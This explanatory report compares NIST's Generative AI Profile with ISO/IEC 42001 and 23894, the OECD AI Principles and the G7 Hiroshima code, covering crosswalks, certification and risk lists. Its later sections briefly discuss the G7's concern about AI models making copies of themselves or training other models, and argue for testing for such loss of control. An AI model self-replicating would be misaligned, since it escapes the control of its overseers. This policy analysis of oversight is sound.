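# NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and international AI standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, the OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

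## What the documents are, whom they bind and what a crosswalk is

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, "the Profile") is voluntary US guidance on the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. The Profile was published on 26 July 2024 and applies NIST's more general AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 ("the Framework"), published in January 2023, to generative systems.

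In the same years, two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, published a pair of AI standards, the OECD revised its AI principles, and the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct. An organization that already follows one of these documents will want to know how much of the others it has covered. Organizations usually check this with a crosswalk, a table that pairs items in one document with related items in another.

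### The Framework

Congress asked for the Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it for voluntary use by any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. The second half of the text, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reproduces, divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organization. Map covers a system's context, meaning its purpose, its users and the people it may affect. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers deciding which risks to treat, with what resources, and what to do after an incident. Govern applies throughout the other three functions. NIST expects most users to move from Govern to Map, but it allows any order.

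Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered outcomes called subcategories. There are 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Under Measure 2.5, for example, an organization demonstrates that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, and documents how far that finding holds outside the conditions in which the system was developed. NIST does not prescribe a method. It also warns against using the Core as a checklist and accepts that some organizations will select only some of the subcategories, so two companies can both follow the Framework and have few outcomes in common.

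The Framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safety; validity and reliability; security and resilience; privacy protection; fairness, which includes managing harmful bias; transparency and accountability; and explainability and interpretability. Some of its vocabulary came from the organizations behind the other documents before anyone drew up a crosswalk. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and an ISO/IEC terminology standard. It also took its definition of "AI actors" (the people and organizations that play an active part in a system's lifecycle) from the OECD.

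Version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework was still current in the summer of 2026, and a revision was in progress, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. On 29 September, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. By 30 September, NIST had renamed its topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

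### The Profile

A profile, in NIST's usage, works out the Framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a particular setting, application or technology. NIST is preparing another for critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026. The generative AI Profile is "cross-sectoral", since the same model may serve a hospital and a bank. NIST begins it with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

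NIST's Generative AI Profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens: CBRN information or capabilities (easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons); confabulation (confident falsehoods, commonly called hallucinations); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration (over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it or undue aversion to it); information integrity (misinformation and disinformation); information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration (third-party data, models and software that nobody has properly traced or vetted).

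Most of the document consists of tables of suggested actions, organized by the Framework's subcategories. The first action under Measure 2.5, the subcategory on validity and reliability, is numbered MS-2.5-001 and reads in full: "Avoid extrapolating GAI system performance or capabilities from narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments." (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI.) NIST tags it with two risks, Human-AI Configuration and Confabulation. Below the table for Measure 2.5, NIST lists the tasks to which the actions are relevant, in this case those of domain experts and of the people who test and validate systems.

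This is sensible advice, but an outsider would struggle to check it because NIST doesn't say how narrow is too narrow. Other actions are easier to check. For example, GV-1.3-007 is to devise a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and a company either has such a plan or does not. The tags also vary in precision. GV-1.4-002, on acceptable use policies, is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks.

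NIST supplied actions for only some subcategories. Under Govern, 15 of the 19 subcategories have actions. The four without them include Govern 2.2, on staff training, and Govern 2.3, under which executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. For subcategories without actions, NIST refers organizations to the Framework and its Playbook, a companion set of practical suggestions, both of which NIST considers already applicable to generative AI. Not every action applies to every organization, because companies that build models have different things to do from those that only deploy them.

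The profile's history helps explain the gaps. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, instructed the Commerce Department to have NIST write a generative AI companion to the Framework. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) drew on public comments and on the Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online group that confined itself to four considerations: governance, content provenance (where a piece of content came from and who has altered it), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those four. For example, four of the nine actions under Measure 2.7, which concerns security and resilience, deal with provenance.

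NIST also restricted the Profile to risks that had an existing empirical evidence base in mid-2024, which matters for any comparison. It left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". The surrounding passage suggests that NIST did this because it thought even the known risks were hard to estimate, given little visibility into training data and an immature science of AI measurement.

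The rule is hard to apply, and NIST arguably did not apply it evenly. The list includes CBRN, although the research NIST cites had found that the language models of the time gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offers. NIST also conceded that some of the capabilities it described were beyond existing tools, so a strict reading of the rule might have excluded CBRN. Yet the twelve risks do not include loss of human control over an AI system. NIST promised that future revisions would add risks as evidence came in, but in June 2026 its Framework page still listed only the July 2024 text.

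### The other four documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. These are consensus standards, meaning national delegations negotiate the text and a recognized standards body approves it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI policies, roles, reviews and controls, but not for how well an AI product performs. An outside auditor can examine the organization and certify that it meets the requirements.

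ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, to AI. It contains recommendations but no requirements, so organizations can't be certified against it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the OECD AI Principles as a recommendation in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five principles describe trustworthy AI, and five recommendations concern national policy. Governments that adhere to the Principles make a political commitment.

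The Hiroshima code is a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 issued in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published reports from companies that choose to describe how they apply the code.

| Document | Author | Date | Kind of text | Addressee | How anyone checks that it is followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
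| The Framework (AI 100-1) | NIST | January 2023 | Voluntary guidance, written as outcomes | Organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | No official check; organizations assess themselves |
| The Profile (AI 600-1) | NIST | July 2024 | Voluntary guidance, written as risks and suggested actions | The same organizations, where they work with generative AI | No official check; organizations assess themselves |
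| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | December 2023 | Management system standard with requirements | Organizations that provide or use AI | Outside auditors can certify an organization |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | SC 42 | February 2023 | Guidance standard | Organizations that develop, deploy or use AI | No certification |
| OECD AI Principles | OECD | 2019, revised 2024 | Intergovernmental recommendation | Governments and AI actors | The OECD tracks national policies; nobody audits companies |
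| Hiroshima code | G7 | October 2023 | Voluntary code of conduct | Developers of advanced AI systems | Voluntary company reports, which the OECD publishes |

None of the six is binding law, though a contract, a purchasing rule or a statute can make any of them compulsory. The entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), classes the Framework as non-binding and voluntary. Bitsight's *Mapping Security Controls to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a security vendor's guide, adds that nobody can audit a company against the Framework and that a company can declare itself aligned. The guide is weak evidence on its own, because vendors have services to sell around this problem. But the Framework's design supports the claim, since an auditor needs a fixed set of requirements and NIST lets each user choose its own subset of outcomes.

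### What a crosswalk shows

The crosswalk between the Framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft supplied and NIST hosts, is a fair example of the form. Govern 1.3 is about deciding how much risk management an organization needs given its risk tolerance. Its row lists three clauses of the draft standard: 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment). The row indicates only that these clauses are related to Govern 1.3. A reader has to compare the two texts to find out whether the clauses cover all of it, cover part of it or go well beyond it.

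One stricter format is set theory relationship mapping, which NIST described in its report IR 8477. The person making the table states for each pair of items whether they are equal, one contains the other, they only overlap, or they have nothing in common. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security controls, applied this method to the Profile in its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026). NIST's own list did not include this mapping as of late June 2026.

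That list, NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, contains submissions from Framework users and a few tables by NIST. To be listed, a crosswalk must map elements of the Framework to a resource that is free to use online, reflect the Framework's contents accurately, and not advertise a product or service. NIST staff check each submission against these conditions. NIST states that a listing does not mean that it endorses the other document or has found that either document comprehensively covers the other's contents.

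Under the accuracy condition, NIST staff check that the table represents the Framework correctly, but the rules contain no matching requirement for the document in the other column. NIST also seems to apply the condition on free resources loosely, since five of the twelve entries map to ISO/IEC texts, and ISO and IEC sell their standards.

Those five are the table for 42001, an original and a revised table for 23894, one for 42005 (on AI impact assessment) and a single table for 5338 and 5339 (on AI life cycles and applications). Most of the recent ones come from INCITS, the American standards committee whose AI group takes part in SC 42's work. Other entries link the Framework to national guidance from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to a framework from the software industry association BSA, and to a taxonomy of trustworthiness from the University of California, Berkeley. One by NIST relates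 the seven trustworthiness characteristics to the OECD recommendation, the proposed EU AI Act and two American policy documents.

Only one entry maps the Profile. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority made it in May 2025 to pair AI 600-1 with AI Verify, the authority's testing framework. The ISO/IEC and OECD entries all map the Framework instead, and the OECD table dates from 26 January 2023, eighteen months before the Profile came out. No entry covers the Hiroshima code, so anyone comparing it with the Profile has to work from the two texts.

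A reader using the listed tables to get from the Profile to ISO/IEC 42001 must therefore go from an action to the general outcome it falls under, and then from that outcome to the standard's clauses. For example, the plan to halt a dangerous system, GV-1.3-007, falls under Govern 1.3, which Microsoft's table matches to the clauses on risk assessment and risk treatment. A company can use this match to see where such a plan would fit in its management system, but not to conclude that the standard requires one, because the table covers the general outcome and not the action. Where the Profile has no actions, as under Govern 2.3, the table doesn't link the standard to anything specific to generative AI.

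The Profile is linked to the OECD Principles through the seven characteristics, and this link is even looser. NIST assigned each of the Profile's twelve risks to one or more of the characteristics. Value chain and component integration is assigned to all seven, and "safe" covers ten of the twelve risks, all except harmful bias and intellectual property. A table that pairs "safe" with an OECD principle therefore links that principle to nearly every risk in the Profile, from weapons information to carbon emissions, and a reader learns very little about any one of them.

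## ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894: a certifiable standard, a guidance standard and the Profile

Some parts of ISO/IEC 42001 bind every certified organization, some apply only to organizations that select them, and the rest are advice. The meaning of a match between a Profile action and an item in the standard therefore depends on which part the item is in.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

Any organization that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must follow the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, as Davies noted in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024). ISO uses the same clause structure in its other management system standards, including those on quality and security, so a company that already has such a system can extend it to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as an Indian national standard, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024).

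Under clause 4, an organization identifies who has a stake in its AI systems and decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Clause 6, on planning, contains much of what is specific to AI. The organization sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks against those criteria and decides how to treat the risks. It also assesses what its systems could do to individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Under clause 8, the organization carries out its plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when it makes significant changes. Clauses 9 and 10 cover monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of failures.

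Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, ranging from AI policy to relations with suppliers and customers. Each control is a sentence or two long. A.8.3, for example, requires the organization to give users and other outsiders a way to report harm from an AI system. Annex B repeats the controls under matching numbers, with "should" instead of "shall", and adds guidance on how to carry them out.

An organization doesn't have to adopt all 38. Clause 6.1.3 sets out how it chooses:

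1. It picks ways of treating the risks it has found and determines which controls they need.
2. It compares those controls with Annex A, to check that it has not left out a necessary one.
3. It adds controls of its own if Annex A is not enough.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one.

For instance, a company that only uses other firms' models might exclude some of the controls on training data, but it would have to say why. The guidance in Annex B is even more flexible, because an organization doesn't have to explain in the statement why it followed or ignored any of it.

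### Audit and certification

Outside auditors check the organization against the clauses and against the controls it has declared necessary. IEC (2025) classifies this as third-party conformity assessment, which means the auditor is independent of the organization and its customers.

Until July 2025, certification bodies had no international standard specific to AI audits and worked from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems in general. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published that month, adds requirements meant to ensure that these bodies have the competence and rigour to assess organizations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems. The British Standards Institution's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the standard sets specific competence criteria for auditors because the market is new. Quinn (2025) reported that the standard was designed to avoid a "wild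 west" of unchecked vendors.

BSI has a commercial interest here. The sales page for the 2026 European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 from Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2026), lists BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV as accredited certification bodies. Even so, the worry is reasonable, and it applies most to certificates issued before July 2025.

Microsoft is one large AI developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. FSI-AgentGov, an online set of controls for governing AI agents, cites Microsoft's own documentation for this and notes that the certificate covers specific listed AI services. A customer would need to check whether the service it is buying is on the list.

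### ISO/IEC 23894 and its crosswalk

ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI context and recommendations where SC 42 thought them necessary. Clause 5 covers building risk management into an organization through leadership, roles and resources. Clause 6 describes the process of setting the scope and criteria, identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and then monitoring and recording the results.

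Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for assessing AI risks, and notes to the preceding clause refer organizations to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on risk management. A company can base its process on 23894, but an auditor will judge that process against 42001.

In August 2025, INCITS/AI revised the crosswalk between 23894 and the Framework, replacing a table that NIST had made in January 2023 from the final draft of the standard. The revised table, which NIST hosts, maps clauses to the Framework's four functions. All 22 subcategories of Measure share one row, which lists clauses on assessing consequences, assessing likelihood, evaluating risks and monitoring, among others. Clause 6.7, on recording and reporting, appears under Map, Measure and Manage. Someone who starts from a single Profile action learns little from the table except that risk analysis is relevant.

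INCITS/AI found no match in the Framework for clause 6.2, on communication and consultation. This is strange because the same table matches clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, to Govern, and Govern 5.1 is about collecting and using feedback from people outside the team that built a system. Both documents cover the subject, so a reader should check the texts before relying on a reported gap.

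The committee was more informative about ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on AI impact assessment. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, it matched the draft standard to the Framework's 19 categories and put a dash beside eight of them, including all four under Manage. An impact assessment therefore won't show a company how to respond to the risks it finds.

### From a Profile action on false citations to ISO/IEC 42001

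Microsoft's table for ISO/IEC 42001 goes down to the subcategories, which makes it the most detailed of the ISO/IEC crosswalks. INCITS and NIST held a workshop on the crosswalk in September 2023, about three months before the standard came out (INCITS, 2023). The table still refers to the final draft, but its clause and annex numbers also work for the published text.

Confabulation, the Profile's term for confident false output, is a good test of the table. One action under Measure 2.5, MS-2.5-003, is to check the sources and citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during later monitoring. NIST tags it with confabulation and no other risk. Suppose a company sells a legal research assistant, for which an invented court case would be a serious failure. Microsoft matches Measure 2.5 to four items in Annex B:

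| Item in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the organization should do | Where a citation check could fit |
|---|---|---|
| B.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define test methods, test data and criteria, and evaluate the system against the criteria | Among the tests |
| B.6.2.5, deployment | Write a deployment plan and set requirements to meet before release | Among the release criteria |
| B.6.2.7, technical documentation | Document the system for each audience, which can include its error rates and validation records | In the test records |
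| B.8.2, information for users | Give users the information they need, which can include accuracy and potential harms | In a warning about false citations |

The general duty to validate and document does carry over. The company has to decide how to test the assistant, write down the criteria it must meet, and give users the information they need. The standard is more demanding than the action in one respect. Under B.6.2.4, if the assistant can't meet the criteria, the company should reconsider the assistant's intended use or performance requirements, or find a way to manage the shortfall.

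The four items omit both the named risk and the specific test, since none of them mentions confabulation or citations. The company could give the assistant a multiple-choice law exam, set a pass mark, record the score and tell users about it. It would then have something to show an auditor under all four items, even if it had never checked whether the cases the assistant cites exist.

An auditor could still object under Clause 6.1.1, which requires the organization to determine its risks according to the system's intended use. A risk assessment for a legal assistant that left out the risk of invented cases would be hard to defend. But the auditor would have to know that language models invent cases, which is a practical reason why the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 matter.

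The match has two further weaknesses. First, MS-2.5-003 also applies during monitoring, which the standard covers in B.6.2.6, but Microsoft lists B.6.2.6 under Measure 2.4 and not under Measure 2.5. Second, the table cites the guidance in Annex B throughout but never the controls in Annex A. The control behind B.6.2.4 is A.6.2.4, which requires the organization to define and document verification and validation measures and specify criteria for their use. Details such as how well the test data represent real use are only guidance.

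Neither document sets an acceptable rate of false citations. The Profile's action is more specific about what to check, but it sets no minimum number of answers to review, so a company could check ten and claim to have followed it.

### Incidents

The result is similar for incidents, although each document has details the other lacks. Action GV-4.3-002, under Govern 4.3, is to define the minimum contents of an incident report. NIST suggests a system ID, a title, the reporter, the source, the data reported, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. Microsoft matches Govern 4.3 to nine items in Annex B, of which B.8.4, on communicating incidents, is the closest.

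Under B.8.4, a company should have a documented plan for telling users about incidents. It should also know its obligations to notify them and others, since laws and contracts can specify which incidents it must report, to whom, how quickly and in what detail. B.8.4 doesn't include the list of fields in the Profile's GV-4.3-002, so a company that followed only B.8.4 might notify everyone on time with reports too thin to compare. A company that followed only GV-4.3-002 could keep consistent records and still miss a legal deadline, because that action doesn't address deadlines or authorities.

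Microsoft's placement of B.8.4 is odd. The item appears under Measure 2.1, which is about documenting test sets and metrics, but not under Manage 4.3, the Framework's outcome on communicating incidents to the people they affect.

### How far to trust the 42001 table

NIST has a method for making mappings more informative than this. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes several styles of mapping, of which a plain crosswalk conveys the least. In a "supportive" mapping, the person making the table states whether one item supports another and can add how. The supporting item may be an example of the other (one of several ways to achieve it), integral to it (a necessary part) or a prerequisite for it.

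This vocabulary fits the legal assistant well. Checking citations supports B.6.2.4 as an example, because it is one way to validate a system but a company can use others instead. If Microsoft's table had included that label, nobody could have taken the match to mean that a certified company checks citations.

NIST published the method in February 2024, after the workshop, and intended it for cybersecurity and privacy documents, so it would be unfair to fault Microsoft for not using it. Scarfone and colleagues also accept plain crosswalks where the items differ in kind or the mapper has few resources, but they say a plain crosswalk needs a documented use case, because readers have no other clue to what a match means. Microsoft's table includes no statement of who should use it or for what.

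NIST's hosted copy also contains plain errors. It labels B.2.2 "AI policy" in several rows but "Customers", the title of B.10.4, in the row for Map 1.4, so a reader can't tell whether the number or the label is wrong. It correctly labels B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" twice, but once labels it "Management review inputs", the title of clause 9.3.2. All these errors are in the ISO/IEC column, and NIST's listing conditions require accuracy only about the Framework.

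A more serious problem is that the table gives every one of the 72 subcategories at least one match, and some of the matches are poor. For example, Govern 1.7 is about retiring AI systems safely, but its only match is B.6.2.6, which in the published standard covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support and doesn't mention retirement. A dash, as INCITS/AI used for 42005, would have been more accurate.

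The Secure Controls Framework, the private catalogue of security controls, has published more precise mappings. Its *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches each part of ISO/IEC 42001 to a control in the catalogue and labels the match with a type of relation and a number for its strength. The strength number is an addition to NIST's method. For example, the standard's clause on terms and definitions "intersects with" a control on standardized terminology, with a strength of 5.

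Combining this table with the Secure Controls Framework's similar table for the Profile is often not a valid way to match Profile actions to clauses of 42001. An action and a clause may both overlap with the same control and still have nothing in common, because they may overlap with different parts of it. The match is valid only when the relations are stronger than overlap, for instance when the clause contains everything in the control and the control contains everything in the action.

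### The Singapore crosswalk

Singapore's table of May 2025, which NIST (2025) hosts, avoids one of these steps by mapping the Profile's actions directly. It pairs them with items in AI Verify, which combines standardized tests with checks on a company's processes, under 11 principles. The row for the citation check reads simply:

| Profile action | AI Verify |
|---|---|
| MS-2.5-003 | Robustness 6.7.2 |

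The table's stated purpose is to help organizations align their work with both countries' recommendations. But it has no relation types either, and direct mapping doesn't guarantee a close match. Robustness 6.7.2 is also the match for two very different tasks: documenting the use of human expertise (MS-2.5-002) and tracking human-like imagery and language in interfaces (MS-2.5-004). The table maps GV-4.3-002, the action on incident reports, to Accountability 9.5.4, along with 14 other actions.

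### What a certificate shows about a generative model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a buyer only weak evidence that a chatbot is accurate or safe, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy and no test that a model must pass. The organization decides what the certificate will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and, with reasons, which controls to leave out. Two companies could hold the same certificate even though only one of them checks its chatbot's citations before each release.

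There is still a good case for certifying processes, because AI measurement is immature, as NIST accepts in the Profile, and even common test datasets can contain labelling errors. If SC 42 had written a benchmark and a pass mark into the standard in 2023, companies would probably now be passing an outdated test. Rules about process last longer, and they still require a company to write down its criteria, keep records, repeat its assessments when the system changes and correct what goes wrong. An auditor can catch a company that sets criteria and then ignores them.

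This argument is stronger for some risks than for others. It is hard to measure whether a model would give real help to someone building a weapon, so requiring a serious process may be the best a standard can do. But a standard could require a check that cited court cases exist without waiting for better measurement science, because that is easy to verify. The lack of a citation test in ISO/IEC 42001 has more to do with the standard's breadth, since it also has to suit systems that never cite anything. SC 42 has a separate project on the risks of generative AI, TS 25568.

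For now, a buyer who cares about confabulation should ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the validation criteria as well as the certificate. These would show whether the seller considered false output and how the seller tested for it. The seller can refuse, because the standard requires an organization to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". For this situation, the Profile's action GV-6.1-006 is to include contract clauses that let the buyer evaluate a supplier's generative AI processes and standards.

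## The OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima code: shared aims and different lists of risks

Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but there is no certification for the OECD AI Principles or the Hiroshima code. Both texts have aims close to the Profile's, but the G7 and NIST each named some risks that the other left out. NIST considered the ones it left out speculative.

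### The OECD Principles and their 2024 amendment

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
- 1.2, human rights, democratic values and the rule of law: AI should respect all three, which means treating people fairly and protecting their privacy.
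- 1.3, transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
- 1.5, accountability: organizations should be able to trace the data and decisions behind a system, and should manage its risks at every phase of its life.

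The OECD Council adopted the first version of the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative systems. On 3 May 2024 it amended the Principles in response to general-purpose and generative AI (OECD, 2024). The Principles then had 47 adherents, including the EU.

Under the amended text, organizations should address misinformation that AI amplifies, guard against misuse, work with suppliers on risk, and have a way to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The Council also added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. NIST covered all of these subjects in the Profile, published twelve weeks later.

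### What NIST's OECD table can't cover

NIST's table is older than both texts. In NIST's *Crosswalk* of January 2023, words from the OECD recommendation stand beside each of the Framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Two of the rows read:

| Framework characteristic | OECD recommendation |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable (includes accuracy and robustness) | Robustness: "AI system lifecycle phases involve verification and validation" |
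| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human-centered values and fairness |

The OECD has since changed the wording in both rows. For example, principle 1.2 used to be headed "Human-centered values and fairness". A reader can still work out which passages NIST meant.

The gaps in coverage are more serious. The OECD deals with the environment in principle 1.1, which the table omits. NIST assigns the Profile's environmental risk to two characteristics, "safe" and "accountable and transparent", so a reader who follows the table finds the OECD's text on safety and transparency instead.

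The table is slightly more useful for information integrity. It links that risk, through "safe", to principle 1.4, where the OECD now mentions information integrity. But it doesn't link the risk to principle 1.2, where the OECD put its 2024 passage on misinformation and disinformation.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. In October, they welcomed the finished code of conduct and promised to review and update it (G7, 2023). On 1 December, their digital ministers made the code part of a package that also included an OECD analysis, joint projects and 12 guiding principles for everyone involved with AI. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) says the code gives developers more detail on 11 of those 12 principles.

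The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds explicitly on the OECD Principles. Its eleven actions are, in brief:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including by testing before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
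4. Share information and report incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritize research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritize systems that address major problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
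10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Much of the detail under these headings is optional. The G7 often "encourages" a practice or recommends it "as appropriate".

### Four subjects in common

NIST lists no crosswalk for the code, so the pairings below are unofficial and come from comparing the two texts. They are organized by the four considerations that NIST's working group used for the Profile, each of which has a counterpart among the G7's actions.

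| Consideration | Hiroshima code | The Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Action 5: adopt and disclose risk policies, and train staff in them | Policies and plans under Govern, such as a plan to halt a dangerous system |
| Content provenance | Action 7: marks that identify the model or service behind a piece of content | Records of the origin and history of outputs and training data |
| Pre-deployment testing | Action 1: internal and independent outside tests, at several points in a system's life | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), field tests and user feedback |
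| Incident disclosure | Action 4: share safety information and report incidents | Incident reports with set fields, and guidelines for public reporting |

A company that has worked through either the G7 code or NIST's Profile will have done part of the work for the other. On governance, the G7 expects developers to train staff in their duties and the organization's risk management practices. The Profile's training actions, under Map 3.4, cover digital content transparency and proficiency in managing the risks of generative AI. On provenance, the G7 expects the mark on content to identify the service or model that made it. NIST suggests the record could also include the time, the place and any later changes. An image that met only the G7's minimum could show which model made it, but not that somebody had edited it afterwards.

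NIST's profile has more detail than the G7 code on who should do the testing, whether members of the public, experts in a field such as medicine, a mixture of both, or people working with a generative AI system. The G7 code is more specific about which dangers to test for, and under action 3 the G7 expects developers to publish red-teaming results.

NIST took its definition of an AI incident from the OECD. But NIST noted in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and the G7 didn't create one in its code. A developer could follow both the NIST profile and the G7 code and still have to decide which authority to tell and how soon.

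### Where the lists of risks differ

Under action 1, the G7 lists risks that developers should consider when they design tests. Several are also in the Profile, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful bias, loss of privacy and disinformation. The G7 adds the risks of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". It also lists systems that could control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

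None of the Profile's twelve risks covers self-replication or models that train other models. The closest passage describes "model collapse", in which a model trained on too much AI-generated data produces less varied output. That is a quality problem and has little to do with whether people can control the model.

The gap follows from NIST's decision to leave out speculative risks from future systems. The G7 set no such limit, but its code only requires developers to "devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate". A developer that ran a full set of replication tests and one that discussed the subject for an hour could therefore both claim to follow the code.

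NIST's caution makes sense for guidance that a hospital or a bank might use, because they need risks they can recognize and act on. It is harder to defend for developers of the strongest models. If a developer waits for solid evidence of self-replication before testing for it, that evidence may come from an incident. The G7 code mentions this risk only in weak terms, but that is arguably better than omitting it, as the Profile does.

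The Profile covers more of the problems that ordinary users meet. It includes confabulation, over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it and sexual abuse imagery, none of which is on the G7's list of risks. The closest passages elsewhere in the G7 code are about reporting a model's limitations and about research on protecting children.

This difference partly reflects the intended readers. The G7 wrote for organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", while NIST wrote for any organization that builds or uses generative AI. A clinic that buys a chatbot falls under the Profile but not, on a natural reading, under the code. The G7 did not define "advanced" precisely, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa think it probably wanted to leave room for later changes in the technology.

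### The OECD's reporting framework

The G7 decided in March 2024 that it wanted a way to monitor how organizations apply the code, so the OECD built a reporting framework. It piloted the framework that summer and launched it in February 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the task force that advised on the design, and all four later filed reports. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists all the task force's members.

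According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the original questionnaire had 39 open-ended questions in seven sections, with no set length for the answers. Organizations explained, for example, how they assess risks, handle incidents and tell users that AI made a piece of content.

For reporting, the OECD defined "advanced AI systems" broadly enough to cover almost any AI system. The first organizations to report therefore included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Its report ran to 14 pages, compared with 10 for Anthropic's and 60 for Microsoft's. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reporting organizations by late November 2025, nine of them Japanese and seven American. A 25th report followed in December.

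The OECD states on its submissions page that it does not review, screen or verify the reports it publishes, and that its recognition of participants does not certify that they comply with the code. It adds that taking part is not equivalent to complying with any other framework, so a report does not prove that a company follows the Profile either.

Analyses of the reports have found that organizations are taking steps to manage AI risks, but that the reports offer little basis for comparison. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) covered the first 20 reports. According to a summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organizations told users when AI was involved, but only some larger firms were trying out technical tools such as watermarks. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

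Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organizations described company-wide practices, 10 combined those practices with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Two companies' testing is hard to compare when one report describes company-wide policy and the other describes a particular model.

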